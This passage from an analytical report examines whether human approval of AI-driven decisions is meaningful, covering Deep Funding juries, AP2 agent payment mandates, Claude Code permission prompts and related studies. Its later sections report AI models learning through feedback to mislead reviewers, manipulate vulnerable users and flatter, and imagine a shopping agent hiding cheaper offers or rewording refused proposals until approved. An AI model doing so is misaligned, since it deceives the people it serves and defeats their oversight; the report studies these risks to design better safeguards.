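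Squaring gives extreme answers a lot of influence. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. A model that weighted the two equally would receive a penalty of 47.7 for that comparison, about as much as for 40 comparisons with a multiplier of three. Huber loss, an alternative, squares small errors but increases the penalty only linearly beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the juror's answer would count about as much as 11 comparisons with a multiplier of three.

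Reducing the answer's influence makes sense only if the juror didn't mean it. Allan Niemerg, who later built a new app for the jury, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that Solidity received about 25% of the funding once the organisers reconciled this answer with all the others. The juror had no way to see that result in the original app.

### The rounds so far

Deep Funding's website originally listed $170,000 for repositories and $50,000 for models and shared tools. In the trial, which ran through 2025, 45 jurors made between 628 and 700 comparisons of 45 repositories, depending on the count. Contestants submitted 30 entries, and the organisers used the winner's predictions to divide funds among the repositories. They also ran a prediction market on the same comparisons, where traders staked over $10,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit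 and three made a small loss.

Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, held a prediction contest for its GG23 round in spring 2025. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, model builders had 36 hours to predict how the round would divide $1.5 million. David Gasquez won $5,000 with an error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for guessing and 0.034 for the worst of the 11 entries. The best models mostly used past contributions, the number of contributors and online sentiment. These helped predict which projects would receive the most money, but those projects were not necessarily the most valuable. The predictions didn't allocate any money, although the retrospective suggests using them as a fallback if fake accounts distort a round. It also warns that operators might pick whichever list favours their associates.

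GG24 was the first round designed to let market prices divide the money. Traders buy and sell a token for each repository, and the token eventually pays out according to the weight the jury gives that repository. If a token costs three cents and a trader expects the jury to give the repository 5%, she can buy it and hope to receive five cents. Her purchase pushes the price up. The jury needs to judge only a sample of the dependencies, because traders don't know which ones it will choose and so have to price them all.

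| Round | What entrants predicted | How they were scored | What the predictions decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG23 challenge | The results of a grant round | Root mean squared error | Prizes only |
| 2025 trial contest | Jurors' comparisons | Mean squared log-ratio error | The split between 45 repositories |
| 2025 trial market | Weights fitted to jurors' comparisons with Huber loss | Trading profit or loss | Traders' returns |
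| GG24 contest | Weights derived from the jury's answers | Sum of absolute errors | Prizes |
| GG24 market | Weights derived from the jury's answers | Trading profit or loss | The split of $350,000 |

According to entrants in the forum thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contest's organisers use Huber loss to turn the comparisons into weights, then add up how far each entry is from those weights. The market's split becomes final only when the following round, GG25, ends, so the 3.1% for go-ethereum was provisional.

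A model also helped decide who could take part in GG24. The organisers gathered 201 new repositories, and the winning model from the trial picked the top 80. The other 121 were excluded on the model's ranking alone, like the arts fund's 370. People then removed 27 of the 80 that were inactive or didn't fit the round. The organisers added 44 repositories from the trial without checking them again, plus Deep Funding's own, for a total of 98. The model had performed well on 45 established projects, which is little evidence that it could judge obscure ones.

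### How much the jurors agreed

In the trial, jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. The median multiplier they gave was five, but the median ratio was 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the comparisons. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold.

Disagreement could explain much of that gap even if no juror exaggerated. Suppose seven jurors say B is worth five times A and three say A is worth five times B. Two jurors picked at random from a population split this way would disagree 42% of the time. The squared rule fits the average of their log-ratios, 0.4 × ln 5, which makes B worth 1.9 times A. That ratio is a compromise that no juror proposed, and telling jurors to use smaller numbers would not resolve their disagreement about whether A or B is worth more.

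For a contest entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin calculated the weights with the lowest possible average squared error on 374 of the comparisons. That error was still 4.22, which means that even the best single set of weights typically missed a juror's ratio by a factor of about eight.

The jury may also have favoured more visible projects. A GG24 entrant found that jurors gave, if anything, slightly lower weights to repositories that many others depend on. Jurors favoured finished programs and specifications, and gave only middling ratings to heavily used cryptography libraries. They may have had good reasons or may not have heard of the libraries. The scoring can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the jury's ratings as correct.

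Getting people to judge was harder than the organisers expected. In GG24, they asked each juror for ten comparisons and three originality scores. At two to 20 minutes per question, this came to between 26 minutes and over four hours of unpaid work. About 50 people logged in over three months, and about 20 finished. Most of the data came from people whom Devansh Mehta, one of the organisers, had approached personally, and the best came from sessions he held with a project's maintainers.

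Niemerg recommends making a project eligible for money only if someone connected with it completes the questions. This would bring in people who know the software, but a maintainer who wants only to qualify could click through in five minutes. The organisers partly guard against careless answers by having a committee accept only judgements with strong written reasons. Mehta, who recruits and coaches many of the jurors, is one of the committee's three members and so also helps decide whose answers count.

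### Entries fitted to the answers

duemelin's entry used no information about the software. It treated the contest as a mathematical problem of matching the published comparisons under the published formula. This isn't cheating, and it may be the fairest summary of what the jurors said. But it can't say anything about a repository they never compared, and the whole point of using models is to extend the jury's judgement to those.

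Other entrants fitted the answers too closely. One team, which joined with five hours left, reached first place on the provisional leaderboard partly by using validation data that had become public, and admitted overfitting. Another entry was in the provisional top ten but earned no points in the final ranking, which used answers the entrants hadn't seen, so holding some answers back evidently helped. The team that joined late also found that the organisers had not split the answers as promised, with eight of one juror's comparisons in the training data and two in the test data. With so few jurors, an uneven split can change who wins.

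An entrant in the *Model Submissions GG24* thread revised his originality scores through 22 versions, moving whole categories up or down after seeing the results. His error fell from 0.2191 in the ninth version to 0.1521 in the 21st. Entrants learn a little about the hidden answers from every submission, so some of that improvement may disappear on new answers.

In the trial, Gasquez instead had language models imitate a committee of jurors. A judge of the write-ups noted that this approach ranked very highly even without training data. If a language model can already predict the jury that well, people may be needed mainly where the conventional view of a project is wrong or out of date, and in those cases jurors have to be willing to disagree with the model.

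### A jury with an AI adviser

Niemerg's app, Verdict, makes disagreeing harder. It shows jurors an AI-written summary of each repository and an AI's suggested answer, with a multiplier and a short explanation. He wanted jurors to have a reference point they could accept or reject. Jurors liked the summaries best, and some made comparisons they would otherwise have skipped.

Both aids rely on a ranking Gasquez had made. Niemerg gave the AI that writes the suggestions an answer calculated from this ranking and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. He also gave the AI that writes the summaries each project's rank, so that its wording would match the project's expected importance. A juror who ignores the suggestion may therefore still be influenced by the ranking through a summary that looks neutral. Gasquez also entered the GG24 contest, and if jurors' answers move towards his earlier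 ranking, any similar entry could look more accurate. Niemerg had invited other model builders to supply suggestions, but none had done so when he wrote.

A small nudge can matter because the models are scored against the jury's answers. Suppose a juror would have said on her own that B is worth three times A, but the AI suggests they are equal. If she moves halfway to the AI's suggestion on the logarithmic scale, she answers 1.7. A model that predicted her original view and a model that copied the AI then both score 0.30. If she moves any further, the model that copied the AI scores better. Moving halfway is plausible, since some of Green and Chen's participants moved that far toward a model's estimate.

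The problem is greater for dependencies. Verdict shows maintainers a list with the AI's weights already filled in, and they change the ones they think are wrong. In a list of 70, they might correct four to seven, leaving at least 90% of the AI's weights unchanged. The same weights set the market's opening prices, and the maintainers' answers then settle the market. If traders and maintainers both leave a weight alone, the market will look accurate even though nobody has checked that weight.

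One maintainer argued for giving a dependency a much larger weight because it mattered to upcoming work that the AI had no information about. This is the kind of private information that helped Costello's lenders. Several maintainers also said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case, but they had already seen its list.

A jury with this much help isn't a fully independent standard. Factual summaries written without the ranking would compromise its independence less than suggested answers would, and jurors could record their own view before seeing either. The organisers could also hide all the AI's help from a random half of the jury. If the two halves gave similar answers, there would be much less reason to worry about the AI's influence.

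### Who controls the standard

The case for Deep Funding is that people could not meaningfully review every payment. GG24 covers about 3,000 repositories, including dependencies, so the average share is about $117. Spending ten minutes on each would take 500 hours, and ten minutes is hardly enough to judge a software library. Reviewers would probably approve lists without considering each entry. Deep Funding lets them spend their time on questions they can answer, and nobody has to claim that a person considered each payment. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports Buterin's view that the design involves AI while keeping human agency intact. He also thinks it assumes too much agreement about putting money into a single mechanism.

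The objection to Deep Funding is that no person chooses any particular recipient. If a person had to choose each recipient, none of this money would go out. A maintainer who gets $49 can't ask anyone why another library got $90, because no one made that decision. Yeung and colleagues would let people pay to have the jury evaluate a weight they think is wrong, but few would pay to dispute $49.

This objection seems weak for gifts to software projects but strong for welfare. Nobody is entitled to a Deep Funding payment, and a software library that gets too little this year loses a small bonus. A family refused food because a model predicted that a jury would have refused them loses much more and needs someone who can look at their case, even if the model is right about most families.

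Even for software, the argument works only if different answers from jurors would lead to different payments. In the trial, jurors' answers affected payments because their comparisons determined which model won. The link is less direct in GG24, where payments follow market prices and jurors influence those prices only through what traders expect them to say. Prices for the 98 main repositories started at weights from the trial's winning model, and the organisers reported only $1,500 in trades in their update. They also acknowledged there that the amount of money used to set up a market unduly influences the final weights.

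The figures for go-ethereum suggest that the jury may have had little influence at that stage. In duemelin's fit to the trial comparisons, go-ethereum deserved 15.7% of the money. Even if the 54 repositories added for GG24 deserved half the total, go-ethereum's share would be nearly 8%, or about $27,500, compared with $10,850 at the market price. The traders may have been correcting the jury's exaggerations, or too few of them may have traded to move the price.

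Gitcoin also lets an evaluator or the round operator overrule the market if someone seems to be manipulating it. This safeguard is reasonable, but it gives the final decision to the organisers, who also choose which of the jury's answers to accept. They could show how much the jury matters by publishing the split that its answers alone would produce alongside the market-based split used for payment.

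## AI agents that ask permission to spend

Deep Funding pays people without anyone approving the individual amounts. A shopping agent, AI software that finds and buys products for someone, can work similarly, or it can ask before every purchase. A buyer has more reason to check a proposal than most caseworkers or grants officers, because she is spending her own money. But she usually sees only the products the agent shows her, and she may have just spent several minutes reading its arguments for them.

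### One pair of shoes, two ways to sign

Online payment systems generally assume that a person clicked "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that shops and payment companies could check whether an agent has permission to pay. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that will develop it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The current version, 0.2, added support for payments made while the buyer is absent, as The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports.

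In AP2, a mandate is a signed permission. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a $199 pair of gold trainers.

If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it, which fixes the item and the price. The agent then drafts the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. The trusted surface has to run on ordinary software without a language model, so the agent can't alter what it shows. The buyer sees the shoes, the shop and the price, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, which contain a code computed from the shop's basket. If someone swapped in a $250 pair, the code would no longer match. The wallet provider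 checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with its basket, and the payment goes through.

If the buyer will be absent, she signs limits instead. In the sample, the limits are one pair of these trainers, from one shop, for no more than $200, within an hour. Her mandates also name a digital key that belongs to her agent. Once the agent has a suitable basket, it signs the final mandates with that key and sends them with hers. The shop and the wallet provider then check the purchase against her limits. If the shop isn't sure what she wants, it can require her to come back and approve the exact basket.

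The buyer can make an affirmative choice about the shoes only when she is present. Otherwise she has chosen just the limits, and no human approves the purchase itself. This hardly matters for the shoes, because her limits leave the agent almost nothing to decide. It matters more in another example from the documentation, where the agent may spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets close to the main stage. Version 0.2 defines limits on things like items, sellers, amounts and dates, so software could not check "close to the main stage" unless the mandate listed each acceptable ticket or someone defined a new type of limit.

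Limits can also add up to more than a buyer expects. A mandate for up to $100 a month, repeated 12 times, lets the agent spend $1,200. AP2 has a separate limit for the total, but the buyer has to realize she needs it.

### European rules and the exact amount

European payment law fits the first kind of purchase better. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally authenticate an online payment with two independent factors, such as the customer's phone and her fingerprint. The authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the customer must be told both. If either changes, the authentication is no longer valid, so a customer's approval of €199 to one shop doesn't cover €205 or a payment to a different shop.

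A buyer who signs an exact AP2 basket approves the same two facts and the items. A mandate for "up to €200" fits the EU rules less easily, because nobody knows the final amount when she signs. The rules make exceptions for some small payments and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They also treat payments differently when the payee initiates them under an arrangement the customer has already authenticated. But lawmakers wrote these rules before shopping agents existed, and it is unclear whether the buyer or the shop initiates a payment when an agent makes it.

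The answer affects her right to a refund. If the shop initiated the payment and she never approved an exact amount, she has eight weeks to claim a refund for a charge higher than she could reasonably have expected. Someone who approved "up to €200" would struggle to argue that a €199 charge was unexpectedly high.

### What a signature leaves out

Mandates are most useful when something goes visibly wrong. If the shop charges $250 or sends a different pair, the buyer can use the mandates to show what she approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how to combine them with signed receipts as evidence of what the buyer and each company saw.

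The strength of that evidence depends on who holds the signing key. In one version, the approval screen signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave the buyer. In another, the company that provides the agent displays the mandate and signs it with its own key, so the signature proves only that the company says the buyer agreed. The company must keep this key away from the AI, but AP2 lets one company provide the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

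Even the buyer's own signature doesn't show that she read or understood the screen, or which options the agent left out. Suppose the agent found the same trainers for $150 at another shop but showed her only the $199 pair. Every check would succeed, because the basket is real and she approved it. Like the arts fund's officer with her shortlist, she can judge only the options she is shown.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other text hijack an agent. It therefore uses spending limits to contain the damage if an agent chooses badly. These limits protect well against an agent emptying a bank account, but a $200 limit still allows an agent to overpay by $49.

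Experiments suggest that agents are likely to make such mistakes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the listings. A product's position on the page affected whether agents bought it, and small changes to its description could increase its sales. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market and found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Newer agents may compare offers more carefully. Neither experiment tested whether a human reviewer would notice these mistakes, but a buyer who sees only the chosen product would find it difficult, since nothing on the approval screen would look wrong.

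### Approving 97% of requests

A buyer can also miss a visible mistake if she has stopped reading. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

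These figures don't prove that users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests, but so does one who refuses 30 at random and catches only about one of the bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it, although they may reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

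Anthropic tested attention more directly with a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated checker that can be used instead of permission requests.

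| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands that came early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more requests.

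Adding the testers to auto mode would have helped very little, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 17 of those 116 instead of 6. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot.

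Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no code of their own to protect. The study also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused, so we can't tell from the detection rates alone which was better overall. In an earlier test on real actions, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

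These findings may not apply to payments. A programmer can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, many of them in technical language. Someone buying a $199 pair of trainers sees a price she understands and loses her own money if she makes a mistake, so she will probably check more carefully. But an agent that also handles her groceries, parking and subscriptions might ask 20 times a day, and she could start approving out of habit. She could avoid this by signing narrow limits for cheap, routine purchases and approving only expensive or unusual ones herself.

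### An adviser that makes its case

In auto mode, Anthropic also removes Claude's explanations before an action goes to the checker, so that they can't bias the checker toward a bad decision. Human reviewers lack this protection. AP2 keeps the agent off the approval screen, but it doesn't control what the agent tells the buyer before she gets there. Written rationales alone made MIT Solve's screeners more deferential, and in a conversation an agent can also answer each of the buyer's doubts.

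Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence with real money in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June and later revised. Each of 2,888 online participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, and 1,019 with one of 18 professional fundraisers. The other 341 had a conversation unrelated to the charity. The persuasive chats were in text and typically lasted ten minutes.

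The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and unrelated chat | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Fundraisers and unrelated chat | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
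| AI and fundraisers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as the fundraisers, though the exact multiple is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect is uncertain. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The lack of a detectable lasting effect is little reassurance about payments, because an agent has to persuade the buyer only until she approves.

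The experiment doesn't show that people approved anything bad, since giving to a charity is not a mistake. People may also be more willing to give away a £1 bonus than to spend $199 of their own money. But across their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt it had lied or made things up.

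Their related experiments on political opinions suggest one way to reduce the influence. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters, and appeared almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A shopping app could similarly limit the length of an agent's pitch. The agent would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater, so the limit would help but wouldn't protect the buyer much.

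### Training on approval

An AI can learn to be persuasive from ordinary training, without anyone telling it to. Developers often have people rate a language model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After this training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models were small by current standards and the reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may differ today.

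Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that tested such an agent on typical customers would probably conclude it was honest.

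A milder version of the problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its commercial GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update had made the model excessively flattering. Flattering users is different from hiding a bad purchase, but both can win approval. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

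Training an agent on a buyer's approvals can help it get bad proposals past her, even if she reviews them carefully. Suppose a shopping agent makes 100 bad proposals a year. In 60 of them, the buyer can see the mistake on the approval screen, such as the wrong shoe size. In the other 40, the agent left out a cheaper offer, so she can't see the mistake. She catches all 60 visible mistakes and none of the hidden ones, a detection rate of 60%. The developer then trains the agent on her approvals until she approves everything it proposes.

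The agent could have achieved this by getting the sizes right, in which case she still makes 40 bad purchases. Or it could have learned to say that the wrong size "runs large", in which case she makes all 100. Either way, she approves everything and her detection rate is zero, although she reads as carefully as ever. The developer can't tell from her approvals whether the agent has improved or has learned to hide its mistakes.

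An agent can have a similar effect without any training if it keeps asking. If a buyer has a 60% chance of catching a bad proposal each time she sees it, and the agent rewords it and tries up to five times, about 92% of bad proposals get through. This assumes that she judges each version independently. Many people would remember refusing the same purchase, though they might not after 50 other requests. Anthropic limits retries in auto mode by returning to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A shopping app could go further and stop the agent from proposing anything the buyer has already refused.

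Seeded errors therefore need to resemble the mistakes that the agent has learned to get past people. A buyer who notices a misplaced decimal point may still approve an overpriced pair of shoes if the sales pitch is good. A company could have a persuasive model write the bad proposals for its test, then measure how often buyers reject them.

The buyer also needs information that didn't come from the agent. The approval screen could show prices from a separate search, run by a company that earns nothing from the sale. She would then see the $150 pair next to the $199 one, whatever the agent had told her.

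## What separates a decision from a formality

A buyer who sees the $150 trainers beside the $199 pair has a good reason to refuse the agent's choice and is free to do so. McDonald had good reasons to refuse but could not. Cigna's doctors could refuse to follow the software but, if the reporting is right, never looked for a reason to. The other cases show what else a person needs before her approval counts as a decision.

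### The cases side by side

Cigna and UnitedHealth dispute much of what their rows contain.

| Case | If the person does nothing | Information seen | Time | Freedom to refuse | Incentives | Who chose the options | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH chairman | DOGE cancels anyway | List with short explanations | About three weeks, under pressure | Could object, not remove a grant | Warned to stay on DOGE's side | DOGE | Grants cancelled over his objections |
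| Cigna doctors | No refusal goes out | Codes, with files reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average | Full | Refusals save the company money | PxDx's list of codes | Over 300,000 refusals in two months |
| UnitedHealth staff | No refusal without a doctor | Patient's records | Not reported | Only doctors can refuse cover | Reported target of 1% | Forecast helps set dates for checks | Refusal rate more than doubled, cause unproven |
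| Dutch officials | File awaits review | File, but no reason for the score | Not reported | Could clear a file, not soften the law | Not reported | Risk model | Tens of thousands falsely accused, largely through other failings |
| Polish clerks | Computer's profile stands | Own interview | Too little, they said | Could change the profile | Feared their supervisors | Fixed answers and three profiles | Under 1% of profiles changed |
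| British benefits staff | No advance paid | Request, but no risk rating | Not reported | Full | No financial reason to refuse | Model, plus some low-risk requests | Accuracy of refusals unknown |
| Lenders using SCHUFA | No loan | Score, but not its factors | Not reported | Full | Bad loans cost them money | Credit agency set the score | Low scorers refused "in almost all cases" |
| Credit2B lenders | AI's limit stays on the slider | Private knowledge of customers | Not reported | Full | Own money at stake | AI suggested, lender could pick any limit | Fewer late payments |
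| "la Caixa" reviewers | No rejection | Proposal | Not reported | Either can rescue it | Rescues create work | Algorithms flagged the weakest | One winner among 86 rejections |
| MIT Solve screeners | No decision | Application and AI advice | Not reported | Full | Not reported | AI proposed pass or fail | Reasons increased deference on subjective points |
| Deep Funding jurors | Money follows models or prices | Pairs of projects | 2–20 minutes per question | Any answer | Unpaid | Organisers and a model | Influence on payments unclear |
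| Claude Code testers | Command doesn't run | Text of the command | Not reported | Full | No code of their own at risk | Agent | Caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Shopper approving a basket | Nothing bought | Basket, but not rejected offers | As long as she likes | Full | Own money at stake | Agent | Untested |

In most of these cases, nothing took effect until a person acted, but that alone achieved little. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, although none could run without their approval. Credit2B's lenders had the opposite arrangement, in which the AI's limit stood unless they moved the slider. But they had a reason to check the limit and something to add, and they improved on it. Making the system wait for a person is still useful when the reviewer is ill or has a backlog.

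### Conditions for an affirmative choice

The person also has to form her own view, and experiments show how easily advice interferes with that. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half of each group that a colleague had proposed the 5, and the rest that an AI had.

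When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought an AI had marked it ended up 1.59 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.39 points for those who thought a colleague had marked it. The effect of the label was larger in the paper's regression, at 0.30 points or 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no clear difference.

The teachers were professionals with the answer in front of them, but they corrected less of a harsh mistake when it seemed to come from an AI. When allocating money, the equivalent mistake is wrongly refusing someone. The teachers also rated the AI less favourably than a colleague, so, like the Polish clerks, they deferred to a tool they didn't much respect. The survey used an invented pupil, and teachers might take more care with a real one.

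There is also some experimental evidence on incentives. The EDPS's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes field experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The experiments used one AI designed to reduce bias and one that wasn't. The professionals followed the fair recommendations no more readily than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

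Together, the cases and experiments suggest seven conditions for an affirmative choice.

| Condition | Kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing takes effect until she decides | Plausible only | Part of the definition, but no trial above varied it alone |
| She forms her own view | Causal | Randomised changes to the order, reasons and label of advice |
| She knows something that could expose a mistake | Partly causal | Chance decided which lenders got a slider, but not what they knew |
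| She has time to use it | Case histories | Cigna's doctors, Polish clerks |
| She can refuse without suffering for it | Case histories | McDonald, Polish clerks |
| Her interests fit the purpose of the money | Partly causal | Car lending, hiring and lending professionals |
| She can see options the software left out | Plausible only | Arithmetic of shortlists, recruiters' neglect of low scorers |

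A condition may be essential even if no trial has tested it. No experiment is needed to show that McDonald could not save a grant because he lacked the power to do so. Experiments matter more for questions of degree, such as how many more mistakes a clerk would catch with ten minutes per file instead of five.

### Wagner's warning signs

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if it is essentially automatic and a human only rubber-stamps the results. He considers this more likely if the person has little time, poor qualifications for the task, little support or a lot of legal liability. His other signs are that the person has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse, lacks relevant information, and has no authority to change results or rarely changes them.

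Wagner based the list on content moderation at Facebook, partly self-driving cars and police searches of air passengers. For the searches, software uses passenger records and social media data to suggest whom to stop. He thinks an officer is very unlikely to ignore a suggestion, partly because the police use the results of searches to adjust the software. The officer is still liable if the search turns out to be a mistake.

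Liability can be a warning sign, even though people with something to lose usually take more care, because someone with a lot of liability and little control may be there mainly to take the blame. This fits McDonald, whose name was on the notices.

Wagner's list overlaps with the seven conditions on time, information and authority, and usefully adds qualifications and support. It leaves out financial incentives and what happens if the person does nothing. UnitedHealth's medical directors could meet every criterion on his list even if a target for care coordinators influenced which patients the directors saw. Wagner notes a similar problem at Facebook, where software selects which complaints reach a moderator, but he doesn't include it in his list.

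His least reliable sign is rare disagreement, because it would also count against the NEH chairs who relied on proper peer review.

### Why a better AI can weaken review

An employer can give a reviewer more time and authority but can't directly make her pay attention. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model how her effort depends on the AI. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model, so the projects again look alike at first, and choosing one blindly is worse than choosing none.

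The AI learns what every project is worth with probability *r*, its reliability, and otherwise recommends nothing. The human learns it with probability *h*, which rises with her effort. Suppose she has final authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *aB* to the organisation. If she isn't, she accepts the AI's recommendation when there is one, which is worth *B*. The organisation can therefore expect

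*haB* + (1 − *h*)*rB*.

Effort is a burden to her, so she weighs it against her own reward. Let *s* be the value she gets from the AI's choice, as a share of what she would get from her favourite. A little more effort then benefits her in proportion to 1 − *rs*. This benefit shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable, because she will probably get a decent result without trying. Under one of the paper's simple assumptions about the burden of effort, *h* equals 1 − *rs*.

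The table shows what happens with illustrative values of *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8.

| AI's reliability (*r*) | Chance that the human is informed (*h*) | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.90*B* |
| 30% | 76% | 0.76*B* |
| 60% | 52% | 0.76*B* |
| 90% | 28% | 0.90*B* |
| 100% | 20% | 0.98*B* |

An AI that finds the answer 60% of the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI. The organisation does as well as it would without one only when *r* reaches *a*, at 90%. These figures exaggerate the problem because they are based on a human who always finds the answer without an AI. If her effort responds less to the AI, or her aims differ enough from the organisation's, a more reliable AI is always an improvement.

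The model also supports leaving the final say with the human, because she has more reason to investigate when her answer counts. If the AI had the final say, her chance of being informed would be 1 − *r*. At a reliability of 60%, that is 40%, compared with 52% when she has the final say.

Allocation systems often don't meet the model's assumptions. In the basic version, the AI sometimes gives no answer but is never wrong, so the loss comes from cases where it has no answer and the human hasn't looked. Scoring software gives almost everyone a score, and an inattentive reviewer will also approve its mistakes. The model assumes the human knows how reliable the AI is, but Green and Chen's participants could not tell. It also assumes the human cares which project wins. A caseworker with no stake in the result would make no effort in this model, with or without an AI.

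The model also leaves out rewards for careful checking. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

In an extension, the AI sometimes recommends an inferior project, and the human works harder to avoid relying on it. An organisation could then gain by choosing an AI whose bias the human dislikes, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI". Using such an AI to keep benefits staff alert would be cruel, because each bad recommendation they missed would hurt an applicant.

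The paper has no data on how people behave. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that if a reviewer never finds anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". That is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. The Claude Code testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the theory, but they may just have been tired.

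### Remedies for weak review

| Remedy | How it could help | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's advice | She forms a view that the advice hasn't influenced | Randomised experiment with the public | Reading every file in full |
| Showing alternatives | She can notice what the software left out | Plausible only | More to read |
| Requiring case-specific reasons | She has to open the file | Case histories | Writing time, which may deter overrides |
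| Sending selected cases to people | Attention goes where it is most useful | Simulation and retrospective study | Mistakes elsewhere go unseen |
| Protecting reviewers who disagree | Disagreement no longer hurts her | Case histories | Some careless overrides go unpunished |
| Appeals | The applicant supplies missing facts | Case histories | Applicants do the work |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice has the best evidence, because it made Green and Chen's participants more accurate and greatly reduced the racial gap. But they were still less accurate than the model alone. The method also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save, since 1,000 files at ten minutes each take 167 hours. An organisation could instead ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of the files. The EDPS's TechDispatch notes that this also helps to detect automation bias. A reviewer who often abandons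 a correct first answer after seeing the advice is relying on the AI too much.

Alternatives are useful only if something other than the ranking software picks them, such as a random draw from below the cut-off. Otherwise the arts fund's officer may see the software's top-ranked choir next to three obviously weaker ones.

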